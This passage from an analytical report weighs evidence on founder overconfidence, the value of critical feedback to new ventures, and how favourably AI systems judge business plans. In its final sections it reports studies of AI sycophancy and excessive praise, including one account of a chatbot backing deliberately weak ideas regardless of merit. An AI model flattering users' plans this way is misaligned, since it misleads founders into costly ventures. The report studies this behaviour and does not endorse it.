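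The studies may disagree because their designs differ. In Cain and colleagues' experiments, the people who chose the easy quiz and the people who chose the hard one both thought, on average, that they had done better on the easy quiz, so that belief did little to distinguish the two groups. Bolger and colleagues had participants decide whether to enter at all, which is closer to a founder's decision. Their experiment is also the closest of these to flattery, because it changed participants' confidence instead of only measuring it. It is the better guide here, though one experiment with 96 people isn't much to rely on. If Cain and colleagues are right, praise that raises a founder's estimate of her odds without raising her opinion of how she ranks against others would cause less entry than the forecast assumes.

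Overplacement may also be less common than it appears. Suppose 100 people each run a market stall for a day. Fifty are good cooks, who always sell out, and fifty are poor cooks, who sell out half the time. Seventy-five stalls sell out, and two-thirds of those belong to good cooks. So 75 of the 100 people can correctly conclude that they are probably in the better half. In *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) note that, for such reasons, most findings that people rate themselves above average fail to prove overconfidence. They devised stricter tests and still found overplacement on two easy quizzes. Grieco and Hogarth found none in four experiments that used both easy and hard tasks.

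### What founders think of their chances

In the most quoted survey of real founders, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) questioned 2,994 people. Cain and colleagues report that 81 percent of the founders put their own chance of success at 70 percent or higher, and a third put it at 100 percent. Only 39 percent gave businesses like theirs a chance of 70 percent or higher.

Even if the other 19 percent gave themselves no chance, those answers imply an average estimate of at least 67 percent. Whether that is too high depends on what the founders meant by success. *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, by Robin Hogarth and Natalia Karelaia, cites two very different base rates from earlier research. By the first, 75 percent of new businesses don't survive more than five years, which would make the founders' average at least 42 points too high. By the second, half of firms close within four years,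 but a third of those owners regard the business as a success when they close it. That leaves a failure rate of 33 percent, so the minimum average estimate would match the success rate of 67 percent.

The gap between 81 and 39 percent is more informative because both figures use the same definition of success, whatever it was. It looks like reference-group neglect, since the owners of similar businesses also thought they would succeed. However, the survey included only people who had already started a business. They had reason to think they were better suited to it than most people, and some may have been exaggerating the merits of a decision they could no longer reverse.

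According to Hogarth and Karelaia, a cross-country study by Koellinger, Minniti and Schade (2007) found that confidence in one's own business skills largely determined who started a business. Countries where people were more confident also had more start-ups, which survived at a lower average rate. Flattery on a national scale might produce the same pattern. But Koellinger and his colleagues measured confidence, not overconfidence, and countries differ in many other ways. Where jobs are scarce, for example, more people may start weak businesses because they have few alternatives.

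Founders' low average earnings, described by Åstebro, Herz and Nanda, don't show how far overconfidence drives market entry either. People may accept low earnings because they are overconfident, but also because they like risk or being their own boss. Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007) offer a cleaner test because they studied inventors who carried on after someone else had judged their ideas and told them to quit.

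### Failure without overconfidence

Hogarth and Karelaia object to inferring overconfidence from failure. People who happen to overrate themselves are more likely to enter a market, so they are over-represented among founders even if overestimates and underestimates cancel out across the population.

Their simulation shows how large this effect can be. In one of their markets, 31 percent of people have enough skill to succeed. People's estimates of their skill are right on average and have a correlation of 0.5 with their true skill. Everyone allows for the error in their own estimate and enters only if they expect to gain.

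Out of 1,000 such people, 113 enter and about 40 of them fail. About 94 of the entrants had overestimated their skill, including all of those who failed. A researcher who surveyed these founders would find that most of them were overconfident, though only half of the 1,000 people had overestimated themselves. The survey would also miss another 235 people who would have succeeded but stayed out.

Most entrants can overestimate their skill even when people are too modest on average. If Hogarth and Karelaia lower everyone's estimate by half a standard deviation, only 44 of the 1,000 people enter. Of those 44, about 32 have overestimated their skill and about 12 fail.

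Hogarth and Karelaia call any entry that ends in failure "excess entry", which is a broader standard than the previous section's. The 40 people who failed in the unbiased market had each made a bet that was worthwhile given what they knew. A better-informed adviser might have saved them their money, but telling all entrants to be less confident would also have discouraged people who were going to succeed.

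A rise in failures after people start using AI therefore wouldn't by itself show that flattery caused it. The number of businesses started is just as ambiguous. The table shows two ways advice could change the market with 31 percent of capable people.

| Change | Share who enter | Entrants who fail | People staying out who would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 35% | 26.5% |
| Everyone half a standard deviation more confident | 23.8% | 44% | 23% |
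| Judgment more accurate (correlation of 0.7 instead of 0.5) | 15.6% | 23% | 22% |

Flattering and accurate advice both increase entry and reduce missed opportunities, but flattery raises the failure rate while accurate advice lowers it. A rise in start-ups after chatbots arrived could result from either, so researchers would also need to know how the added ventures fared.

The objection also applies to Camerer and Lovallo. When ranks depend on skill rather than chance, people who know they are good at quizzes have a reason to think they will do better than others, so more of them may sensibly enter. This could explain why profits fell from $19.79 to $10.83 in the sessions without advance notice.

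It can't easily explain the loss of $13.13 per round in the volunteer sessions. People who judge their chances correctly, and enter only when they expect to gain, shouldn't keep losing money as a group. The same volunteers made $13.96 per round when ranks were random, so a simple enjoyment of competing or gambling can't explain the loss either, unless quizzes appealed to them in a way that a random draw didn't. Reference-group neglect remains a good explanation, but the loss is the part of the study that Danková and Servátka failed to reproduce.

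### How much entry responds to confidence

None of these experiments directly measures e, the rise in the probability of starting for each extra point of believed success. Camerer and Lovallo varied how they ranked people and counted how many entered, but didn't record how much anyone's estimated odds changed. The second experiment by Cain and colleagues comes closer. It implies that if a person is evenly torn between the two contests, and then comes to believe that her score on one quiz, relative to other people's, is one question better than she had thought, her probability of choosing that quiz rises from 50 to about 57 percent. But this is a choice between two contests, and our founder is choosing between a café and her present job.

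We can estimate e roughly from Hogarth and Karelaia's simulation. They raised everyone's confidence by half a standard deviation in three markets that differ in how many people could succeed. Under their assumptions, this raises the estimated chance of success for a person near the threshold from about 43 percent to about 55 percent, a shift of 11 to 12 points. Dividing the increase in entry by that shift gives e.

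| People able to succeed | Enter before | Enter after | Rise in entry per point of belief (e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 78.5% | 90.2% | 1.0 |
| 31% | 11.3% | 23.8% | 1.1 |
| 16% | 1.4% | 4.4% | 0.3 |

In all three markets, about half of the added entrants fail, compared with 24 to 38 percent of those who would have entered anyway. The value of e is lowest in the toughest market because few people there are close to entering. But entry triples in that market, the largest proportional increase of the three.

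These values are probably too high for real founders, because people in the simulation enter as soon as they expect to gain. A real person may think her idea is excellent and still be unable to get a loan, leave her job or persuade her husband. A reasonable range for the forecast is 0.1 to 1, with 0.3 as a middle value. The low end assumes that such obstacles stop most of the people who would otherwise have started a business because they rated their chances more highly.

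The overconfidence that founders have before they ask a chatbot, b, is probably above zero in markets that look easy, such as cafés, and may be below zero in markets that look hard, but the evidence doesn't give a reliable estimate of its size. The range of 0 to 10 points used in the previous section is still fair for easy markets, so the losses per added venture calculated there still hold.

The value of e could be badly wrong if the people who ask chatbots about their ideas differ from the simulated population. People already looking at premises may be close to their threshold, so a few points of extra belief could lead many of them to enter. If most have already made up their minds and want help with the menu, e could be close to zero.

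## What critical feedback is worth to new ventures

The harm from losing criticism depends on how often criticism makes founders stop and how often the critics are right. The evidence on this is better than for most steps in the forecast, because several researchers have compared founders who received criticism or training with similar founders who didn't. Most of these founders had already begun work on a venture, so the results apply more directly to the decision to abandon a venture than to the decision to start one.

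### Telling losers how badly they lost

Howell (2021), in *Learning from Feedback*, studied new venture competitions, where founders present their businesses to judges. The judges ranked the ventures in every competition. Some competitions told founders only whether they had won, while others also privately emailed each founder her rank. Howell found that telling founders they ranked low raised abandonment of their ventures by 13 percent.

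In a working-paper version with the same main result, Howell covers 4,328 ventures in 87 competitions, 34 of which told founders their ranks. The organisers didn't advertise that they did this, so founders who wanted criticism couldn't easily seek it out. Low-ranked founders presumably had worse businesses and would have given up more often anyway. Howell therefore tested whether the gap in survival between low-ranked and high-ranked losers was wider where founders knew their rank. A venture counted as surviving if it had at least one employee besides the founder in August 2016.

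| Losing ventures | Founders didn't know their rank | Founders knew their rank |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half | Baseline | 7 points more likely to survive |
| Lower half | 6 points less likely to survive | 8 points less likely to survive |

The gap in abandonment between the two halves was about 6 percentage points without ranks and 15 with them. Howell's estimate of the effect is the difference, 8.6 points before rounding. The published figure of 13 percent expresses that difference relative to the 66 percent of all ventures that founders abandoned. A May 2017 draft by Howell put the increase at about 26 percent, so the estimate has not been very stable.

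Founders giving up may not account for all of the 8.6 points. In the bottom row, knowing one's rank made a difference of only 2 points. Learning that they had nearly won may have encouraged other founders to continue, which would also widen the gap, and Howell believes that this happened in some cases. But the competitions that revealed ranks had more mature ventures, which were likely to survive longer anyway, and this could hide some of the closures in the bottom row. The true increase in abandonment among low-ranked founders is therefore probably between 2 and 9 points.

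One competition, the Cleantech Open, revealed ranks only in 2011. A low rank reduced survival by 11 to 13 points more that year than in other years. The sample is small, but this comparison makes it less likely that differences between competitions explain the main result.

### Who listened

The number of judges mattered most. The effect of negative feedback was 29 points larger when the number of judges was above the median. It is easier for a founder to believe that one judge misunderstood the idea than that a dozen did.

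Founders responded less if they had already raised outside money (by 15 points) or had incorporated (by 11). Women's survival rate fell by 18 points and men's by 7, although the difference was not statistically significant. Low ranks for the finances, business model, market or team led founders to quit, but not low ranks for the product or presentation. Howell suggests that founders thought they knew more about their own technology than the judges did.

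These differences suggest that our café owner would be most open to criticism before she signs the lease, and that her brother-in-law's doubts would influence her much less than a panel's, even if he is right about trade in January.

### Training founders to quit

*Learning to Quit?* (Bailey, Fehder and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 553 science and technology startups in 12 US co-working spaces. Half a day of training a week for six weeks made startups more likely to close and made them close sooner. The trained startups that survived raised more money, employed more people and had higher revenue than the surviving startups in the control group.

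In a June 2024 draft, Bailey and colleagues reported that 34 percent of the untrained startups were still open after three years, compared with 26 percent of the trained ones. The trained startups closed about 105 days sooner on average. All the startups received $1,000 for taking part, so the money can't explain the difference. Some founders in the training group skipped the sessions, so the effect on those who attended was probably larger.

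The results for survivors are harder to interpret, because training could increase the share of survivors that raise money without helping any startup raise it. Suppose that 34 of 100 untrained startups survive and 10 of these raise money, which is 29 percent of the survivors. Now suppose that training 100 similar startups only persuades eight hopeless ones to close. Then 26 survive and 10 still raise money, which is 38 percent of the survivors.

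Counting every startup, including those that closed, avoids this problem. In the example, 10 of every 100 startups raise money with or without training. In the experiment, counting all startups, those that received training were 8.5 to 10 percentage points more likely to raise venture capital, and their peak employment was 21 to 28 percent higher. Closures of weak startups alone can't explain these differences, so the training helped some startups grow, or at least helped them impress investors. The revenue result compares only survivors, so it could come entirely from the closure of weaker firms.

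Bailey and colleagues also estimate that trained startups raised three to four times as much money. That figure is less reliable because many startups raised nothing, and the method for including those zeros can strongly affect the estimate.

The trainers taught founders how to estimate demand and how much growth investors would expect. They didn't tell anyone to quit, but some founders apparently concluded that their startups would fall short. After closing, trained founders were also 9 to 11 percentage points less likely to start another company straight away. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that some of the startups that closed early might have succeeded.

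The same training would probably do less for a café. The experiment excluded food trucks and other ordinary businesses, and the founders who took part had high growth ambitions. In *Behind the GATE Experiment*, Fairlie, Karlan and Zinman (2015) studied a randomized US programme open to a much wider range of would-be business owners. They found that training raised business ownership in the short run but found no sign of lasting effects.

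### Doubt or better judgment

Founders who drop more of their ideas may have become better at telling good ones from bad, or just more pessimistic. The best evidence on this comes from *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024), which combined four randomized trials involving 759 firms in Milan, Turin and London. Food services made up 18 percent of the firms, so this sample is closer to our café than the American ones are.

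Both groups of founders took a business course, learned the same tools and got feedback from instructors. Only the treatment group learned to use the tools as a scientist would, by writing down why the business should work, turning each reason into a claim that could prove false, and testing it. *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes* (Coali, Gambardella and Novelli, 2024) gives the example of a laundry service in Milan whose founder believes that working couples want to collect their clothes after the shops close. She might set a threshold before surveying them, such as at least half liking the idea. If most want home delivery instead, she can change that part of the plan and keep the rest.

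Camuffo and colleagues found that this method raised the share of founders who dropped their projects by 9.8 percentage points. Across all the firms, 34 percent dropped theirs. The treated founders also stopped 2.7 weeks earlier on average. They were 8.3 points more likely to make exactly one major change of direction, and less likely to make more than two. One London founder who sold electronics came to believe that customers cared more about solving a problem than about technical details. He tested this by advertising memory cards as solutions for particular devices, and those cards sold much better than the rest.

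Treated firms earned about €7,000 more on average, but this result is sensitive to outliers. Many firms earned nothing, and one earned nearly €1.5 million, enough to raise its group's average by about €3,900.

Camuffo and colleagues think the method helps founders search more efficiently for good ideas and makes them more aware of how an idea could fail, which they call "methodic doubt". Because more founders quit, the researchers conclude that this doubt had the larger effect on the decision to stop.

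Coali and colleagues studied that doubt more closely in the 382 founders from two of the same trials, repeatedly asking them to rate their project's value from 0 to 100. Founders who had learned the scientific method lowered their ratings within the first eight weeks, while the others hardly changed theirs until later. The early drop didn't come only from founders who gave up their projects, since trained founders who carried on also became less optimistic early.

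By the end of the trials, 45.3 percent of the treated founders had quit, against 31.8 percent of the control group. Coali and colleagues found no sign that the treated founders had simply become too pessimistic, in which case they should have dropped some better projects than the control group did. Two consultants who didn't know which founders had been trained scored the treated founders' dropped projects no higher than the control group's. Only 1.2 percent of the treated founders' dropped projects and 1.6 percent of the control group's had attracted outside funding.

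This is reassuring, but the test could easily have missed a real difference. The funding percentages amount to about one project in each group, and the consultants judged the founders' pitches before any improvements.

The selection problem also affects the funding results. Counting everyone who began the trials, about 12 percent of treated projects and 7 percent of control projects received funding, or 22 projects against 14. Among only the projects that continued, the shares were 20.2 and 9.9 percent, which makes the treated projects seem to have done twice as well. Better judgment may explain part of the smaller gap among all who began, but a difference of eight projects could also be luck.

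About five years later, the difference in quitting had disappeared, and the control group had dropped slightly more of its projects overall. More of the treated founders' projects had become companies. In these trials, founders without the scientific method mostly lost time, because they worked on their weak projects for longer before giving up on them.

### Classmates, accelerators and Start-Up Chile

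Lerner and Malmendier (2013), in *With a Little Help from My (Random) Friends*, studied Harvard Business School students, who are assigned to sections that happen to contain different numbers of former entrepreneurs. Students who hadn't yet started a business were less likely to start one after graduating if their section had more former entrepreneurs. The whole decrease was in unsuccessful companies.

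Lerner and Malmendier suggest that experienced classmates helped others see the flaws in their ideas. They didn't observe the conversations, so stories about running a company may instead have put off students who weren't very committed. Either way, this is the most relevant evidence for our café owner before she signs the lease. The classmates' feedback is also a good example of criticism that a chatbot could displace.

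Accelerators are programmes that give groups of young companies a few months of mentoring, often in return for a small stake. In *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?*, Yu (2020) compared companies that had been through one with similar companies that hadn't. The accelerator companies closed earlier and more often, and those that closed had raised less money. Yu attributes this to accelerators helping founders find out sooner whether a company is any good. But this wasn't a randomized experiment, so the difference may arise because accelerators choose companies whose prospects become clear quickly.

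*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2018) compared ventures just above and just below the selection cut-offs of Start-Up Chile, a government-backed accelerator. Money and office space alone had no detectable effect. Ventures did better when founders also received entrepreneurship schooling, which included being held to account for their progress. The schooling came as a package, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from accountability.

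In a field experiment at Start-Up Chile, Wagner tested written feedback on business plans. SSTI, a US organisation that promotes technology-based growth, reports that the experiment covered 88 companies and that Wagner checked whether they were still active online four years later. Wagner concluded that the feedback could help companies last longer, either because the advice was good or because the feedback made founders more willing to listen to others.

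That result can be consistent with the others, where criticism led to more closures. Useful criticism can help founders improve a business worth saving or close one that isn't, so its effect on survival depends on which kind is more common. Counting only closures would miss part of its value. A still-active website is also weak evidence that a company is doing well.

### When founders ignore the critic

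Criticism has no value if the founder ignores it. Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza studied Canadian inventors who had paid experts for an independent evaluation of their inventions. Of those advised to stop, about a third kept spending money and about half kept spending time. Inventors who were more optimistic, or who had already spent more, were more likely to continue.

The inventors who continued despite the programme's warning were probably wrong to do so. Kahneman (2011), in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, reports that only five of 411 inventions with the programme's lowest grade reached the market, and none succeeded. These figures don't show how many inventors the advice stopped, because there was no comparison group without it. But they suggest that a large share of the people who most need a clear warning may ignore it, even from a well-informed critic. So we can't assume that every founder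 who gets a flattering reply would have listened to a frank one.

### When the critic is wrong

Critics also reject good ventures. In the earlier café example, a critic who discourages a founder with a 14 percent chance of success saves her $30,000 on average, but one who discourages a founder with a 35 percent chance costs her $75,000 in expected profit. One such mistake cancels out two and a half correct warnings, so criticism does more good than harm in this example only if more than 71 percent of the founders who give up are those with the 14 percent chance.

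Criticism can also be too harsh overall. If founders overestimate their chances by 5 percentage points, criticism that lowers every estimate by 5 points would correct the error, but criticism that lowers them by 10 would leave founders 5 points too pessimistic. In the threshold model, the profit lost on worthwhile ventures that never open would be as large as the original loss from overconfidence.

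Howell's judges had some ability to predict which ventures would later get outside financing. Among the losing ventures, each tenth higher in the judges' ranking was associated with a 1.8 percentage point greater chance of financing, compared with an average chance of 24 percent. But investors may share the judges' tastes, so the rankings may not predict which ventures make money.

Howell looked for successes that feedback might have prevented. Other companies bought 2.1 percent of the low-ranked ventures that knew their rank and 3.2 percent of those that didn't. If feedback caused that whole difference, it prevented about one acquisition for every eight extra closures. Howell considers the acquisitions minor because none had a published price. No low-ranked venture in either group went public. The typical founder is therefore unlikely to lose much by getting feedback, but a sample of a few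 thousand ventures is too small to show much about the rare company that changes an industry. Howell also found that founders with riskier ventures responded less to criticism, and some of them may be right to ignore it.

Mistaken criticism may also harm some capable founders more than others. If women respond to a low rank more than twice as strongly as men, they will abandon more of their good ventures after the same mistaken feedback. This could happen even if a blunt adviser treated everyone identically. Howell's evidence for the difference is weak, though, and she found no sign that founders who quit after negative feedback were less likely to hold leadership jobs later.

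### What makes criticism effective

Each experiment gave one group of founders something that the other group lacked, which helps to show what makes criticism work.

| Study | What both groups had | What only one group had | Effect on quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howell | Judges, questions and a result | Their rank among competitors | 2 to 9 points more among low-ranked losers |
| Bailey and colleagues | $1,000 | 24 hours of training | 8 points more after three years |
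| Camuffo and colleagues | A business course with feedback | A method for testing their own ideas | 10 points more |

Comparison with others appears to matter. All the founders in Howell's study had faced independent judges and heard their questions, but those who also learned their rank acted differently. This fits the earlier evidence on reference-group neglect, since founders can learn from their rank how good the other entrants are. The precision of the feedback seems to matter at least as much, because the effect depended heavily on the number of judges.

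An independent verdict may matter less than it seems. In Camuffo and colleagues' study, founders often dropped ideas after testing them, without an expert telling them to stop. Many of the Canadian inventors ignored an expert's advice to stop. Founders may find a missed target that they set themselves harder to explain away than someone else's opinion.

The case for requiring founders to respond to criticism is plausible but less certain, because Start-Up Chile combined accountability with teaching and mentoring, and founders in Howell's competitions gave up without having to answer to anyone. Esbri's *When criticism becomes an asset* describes research in which academic founders were often willing to rethink key assumptions. Changes to peripheral parts of their ideas weren't linked to better commercial results, and may have been linked to worse ones. For example, if our café owner responds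 to doubts about winter trade by redesigning her menu, she hasn't fixed the problem.

### What a founder loses without criticism

A founder who doesn't get good criticism is about 2 to 10 percentage points more likely to continue with her venture, with 5 points as a reasonable middle value. The low end comes from the cautious reading of Howell's results, and the high end from the trials by Camuffo and colleagues. If continuing with a weak café means an expected loss of $30,000, as in the earlier example, missing the criticism costs the founder $600 to $3,000 on average, with a middle value of $1,500.

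For a founder who is already trading, the delay in stopping may be a better measure. Trained founders stopped between 2.7 and 15 weeks earlier. If a failing café loses $4,000 a month, staying open that much longer would cost between about $2,500 and $14,000. Adding these amounts to the previous ones would count some of the same loss twice.

The experiments measured the effect on behaviour directly, so the range of 2 to 10 points can replace c × e in the forecast for anyone who loses good criticism. Most people who ask a chatbot about an idea wouldn't otherwise have faced a panel of judges or taken a six-week course. If one in ten loses criticism of this quality, the average effect across everyone who asks is 0.2 to 1 point, with a central estimate of 0.5. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and the average effect changes in proportion to it.

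This step could overestimate or underestimate the effect of losing criticism. Most of the evidence concerns ambitious startups that had already begun, and people still deciding whether to open a café might respond more to criticism because they have less invested. But the criticism they lose would usually come from one friend or relative, and could have almost no effect. The dollar figures also assume that the critic is right about the venture, whereas a founder with a good plan could benefit from not hearing mistaken criticism.

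## How favourably AI systems judge business plans

The forecast requires a value for the slant, t, which is the number of percentage points by which AI advice overstates a founder's chances. Suppose our café owner asks an AI for her chance of success and gets an answer of 45 percent, when the true figure is 20. The AI may be flattering her because the plan is hers, it may be optimistic about everyone's plans, or it may lack the information that two cafés on her street closed in March. These causes have different remedies. For example, presenting the plan as a stranger's would remove flattery, but it wouldn't supply the missing information about the closures.

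| Fault | Test | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Present the same plan as the user's own and as a rival's | The user's own plan gets the better rating |
| Optimism tilt | Ask separately for the chances of success and failure | The two answers don't add up to 100 percent |
| Poor knowledge of the market | Compare many forecasts with what happened | The forecasts fail to separate successes from failures |

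If the AI gives the café 45 percent when it is hers and 35 percent when it is a rival's, sycophancy accounts for 10 of the 25 points of error. The other 15 could come from an optimism tilt or from ignorance, and one plan isn't enough to tell which. Over many plans, ignorance alone would make some forecasts too high and others too low, while a tilt would make them too high on average.

### Whose plan it is

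No published study appears to have changed the stated owner of a business plan and measured how a current model's forecast changed. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models agree more with a belief when the prompt states it in the first person. This is consistent with what Sharma and colleagues found with poems and arguments.

*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measured how often AI systems praise excessively, but didn't test whether the rate depends on who owns the idea. Human readers found excessive praise in 17.0 percent of GPT-5.4's responses and 18.6 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. GPT-5.4's rate was zero on a set of economics questions, 26 percent when it judged how profound something was, and almost 50 percent on moral questions. Excessive praise was more common where there was no clear standard to judge by, and business plans rarely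 have one.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a startup founder who fed ChatGPT deliberately weak business ideas and found that it supported them "regardless of merit". ChatGPT might have praised a competitor's ideas just as warmly, so this example doesn't show whether it favours ideas because they are the user's own.

### OptimismBench

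Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for a general tilt in 16 models from eight developers. They wrote 60 short scenarios, ten of them about business. In one, the owner of a neighbourhood clothing store is deciding whether to sell online. She has basic computer skills, and a few regular customers have asked about ordering. The model estimates the chance that the online channel will become profitable and, separately, the chance that it won't. For each pair of answers, the score is

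score = chance of success − (100 − chance of failure)

If a model gives a 60 percent chance of success and a 50 percent chance of failure, its score is 60 − 50, or 10 points. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic.

Fourteen of the 16 models had positive average scores, from 4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small Chinese model. GPT-5.4 scored 10.0. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored below zero, at −5.1 and −7.7, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 6.1. Cho and Koshiyama also give separate business scores for six of the models, from −6.5 for Sonnet to 15.2 for GPT-5.4-mini.

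The scores depend heavily on the tuning that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after this tuning. It raised the scores of all four Llama models by 15 to 41 points and lowered those of all five Qwen models by 6 to 16 points. Developers can therefore change the scores considerably from one release to the next, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all replaced the models in this test.

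### Attempts to remove the tilt

Cho and Koshiyama described the same scenario as a stranger's, as "yours" and as a close friend's, and the results differed by less than 2 points in the two models they tested. They conclude that sycophancy doesn't explain the scores. That seems right for the scores, but we can't infer much from it about how a chatbot treats our founder. None of the three versions had a user say "this is my plan", and they instructed the models to act as outside observers and ignore whether an outcome was desirable.

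When a scenario stated the base rate, the tilt disappeared. For example, every model answered 10 percent when told that an investor funds 10 percent of applicants. But these questions only required the model to repeat a number, so the test doesn't show what would happen if our founder supplied the survival rate for local cafés along with four pages about bicycles.

Cho and Koshiyama also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and told it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, which they count as removing about a third of its excess optimism. They tried the warning on only one model.

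The description of the business had a larger effect than any of this. Adding one favourable sentence, such as one giving the founder ten years' experience in the industry, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, while adding an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10. A good forecaster should respond to such facts, so this isn't necessarily an error. But founders choose which facts to include. If our founder mentions her cooking and leaves out the trade in January, she could get an inflated forecast even from an AI that doesn't flatter.

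The models didn't always use the facts sensibly either. Cho and Koshiyama gave five models series of scenarios in which the evidence grew steadily stronger or weaker. In English, the models got the order wrong in 28 to 33 percent of comparisons.

### Why the score isn't a forecasting error

The 60 scenarios are invented, so the models' estimates can't be checked against real outcomes. The score measures only whether a model's estimated chances of success and failure add up to 100 percent. Suppose the café's true chance of success is 20 percent. A model that estimates a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of failure scores zero, while one that estimates 20 and 70 percent scores −10, even though its estimate of success is correct.

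The word "optimistic" can also mislead. The score equals the two chances added together, minus 100, so a model can get a positive score by exaggerating the chance of failure. In Cho and Koshiyama's opening example, a model gives a startup a 70 percent chance of success and a 15 percent chance of failure. These estimates seem favourable, but the score is −15, which counts as pessimistic.

They published the average answers of six models from a smaller set of runs. The last column below averages each model's estimate of success with 100 minus its estimate of failure.

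| Model | Success (%) | Failure (%) | Score | Combined estimate of success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

Most of the difference between the models disappears in the last column. Gemini Pro rated failure as more likely than success but still counts as optimistic. Claude Sonnet's combined estimate is about the same as Haiku's, though their scores have opposite signs. The positive scores mostly reflect these models' tendency to give too high a probability to whatever the question asks about. Cho and Koshiyama recognise this in GPT-5.4-mini, which they say inflates both answers.

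This still matters for founders, because they probably ask "Will my idea work?" more often than "Will it fail?" They could remove most of this effect at no cost by asking both questions in separate conversations and combining the answers.

The form of the question can change the result completely. In a small trial with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked each model how strongly it would recommend going ahead and how strongly it would recommend not going ahead. Six of the seven scores were now negative, between −13 and −69. Cho and Koshiyama read this as caution, but by the same arithmetic a negative score only means that the model recommended both options weakly, so it doesn't show that an AI would tell our founder to keep her job.

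### Forecasts and outcomes

In the strongest test against real outcomes, the best AI model predicted fundraising more accurately than the human evaluators. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested models on 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended, so the results could not have been in that data. The models compared the projects in pairs and predicted which would raise more. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered about 79 percent of the pairs correctly, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking. The human evaluators, 346 managers and three investors with MBAs, had correlations between 0.04 and 0.45.

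However, a model can rank ventures perfectly and still greatly overestimate their chances of success. If three cafés have true chances of 10, 20 and 30 percent and an AI gives them 50, 60 and 70, the ranking is correct but every estimate is 40 points too high. Csaszar and colleagues didn't test for this. Success in raising money on Kickstarter is also easier to predict than profit, since the result arrives within weeks and depends largely on how a page appeals to strangers.

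Tang, Carson and colleagues (2026), in *DealsFlow*, looked at longer outcomes for 142 investments that a British fund had made at least three years earlier. An ordinary language model scored each company's pitch, and its scores correlated at 0.38 with how much the investment had returned or was now worth. Adding several checks raised the correlation to 0.45. Most of the gain came from a second request that told the same model to look for contradictions and allowed it only to lower a score. Tang and colleagues didn't test whether any second review would have worked as well, but our founder could try something similar by asking the AI to find specific faults in its first verdict.

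These figures may overstate how well the AI judges pitches. Its web searches could return information from after the fund invested, and successful companies leave more traces online. The system found outside support for 64 percent of the factual claims in pitches from companies that later more than doubled in value, compared with 38 percent for companies that the fund wrote off. The sample also includes only companies that professional investors had already chosen to back.

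Results from investor-backed startups are also hard to apply to an ordinary founder because test samples can contain too many successes. *VCBench* (2025) tests whether models can pick successful founders from a sample in which 9 percent succeed, while the real rate is 1.9 percent. It warns that its comparisons with professional investors may not hold at the real rate. A model that treats 9 percent as normal would start with an estimate nearly five times too high.

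An AI can be overconfident without being optimistic. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, found that five older models overestimated by 20 to 60 percent the chance that their own answers to reasoning problems were right. An AI with this fault could be much too sure that a planned café will fail.

### AI and expert ratings

AI ratings are easier to compare with experts' ratings than with business outcomes. Csaszar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI ratings of startup pitches had a 52 percent correlation with venture capitalists' ratings. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, had several AI models rank two sets of 60 business models. Single evaluations, which are what a founder gets by asking one chatbot once, were often inconsistent and biased,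 but rankings that combined many evaluations resembled the experts' rankings.

Newer models may agree more closely with experts. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 scientific research ideas without knowing which system had produced them. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and the experts' scores correlated with one another's at 0.57. However, a model's training data may include most of the literature relevant to a scientific idea, while it won't include much about footfall on our founder's street.

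Correlations between AI and expert ratings also hide excessive generosity by the AI. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that AI ratings of research ideas cluster in the upper middle of the scale, while experts rate weak ideas harshly. If the same is true of business plans, AI is most generous to the worst plans, whose founders most need to hear bad news. Good plans might be rated fairly or even too low, and the average bias across all plans would then understate the harm.

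Experts often disagree about business ideas, which makes their scores an uncertain standard for judging AI. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,000 expert scores for some 300 AI-generated product ideas based on patents. Agreement between experts was often close to 0, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Among experts in language technology, agreement on whether customers needed the product was −0.23, worse than chance. The experts agreed more about which ideas belonged in the better half. AI judges given only the scoring guide also agreed with individual experts at close to chance on many of the criteria. If an AI scores an idea higher than one expert does, the reason may therefore be that the expert is strict.

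### The same advice for everyone

Even an accurate AI could lead to wasted investment if it sent many founders into the same market. AI itself is an obvious candidate. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models 100 questions about investments, studies, careers and startups, requesting the five best suggestions for each. AI appeared in 75 percent of the lists and in nearly every startup list. Where it appeared, it was usually first.

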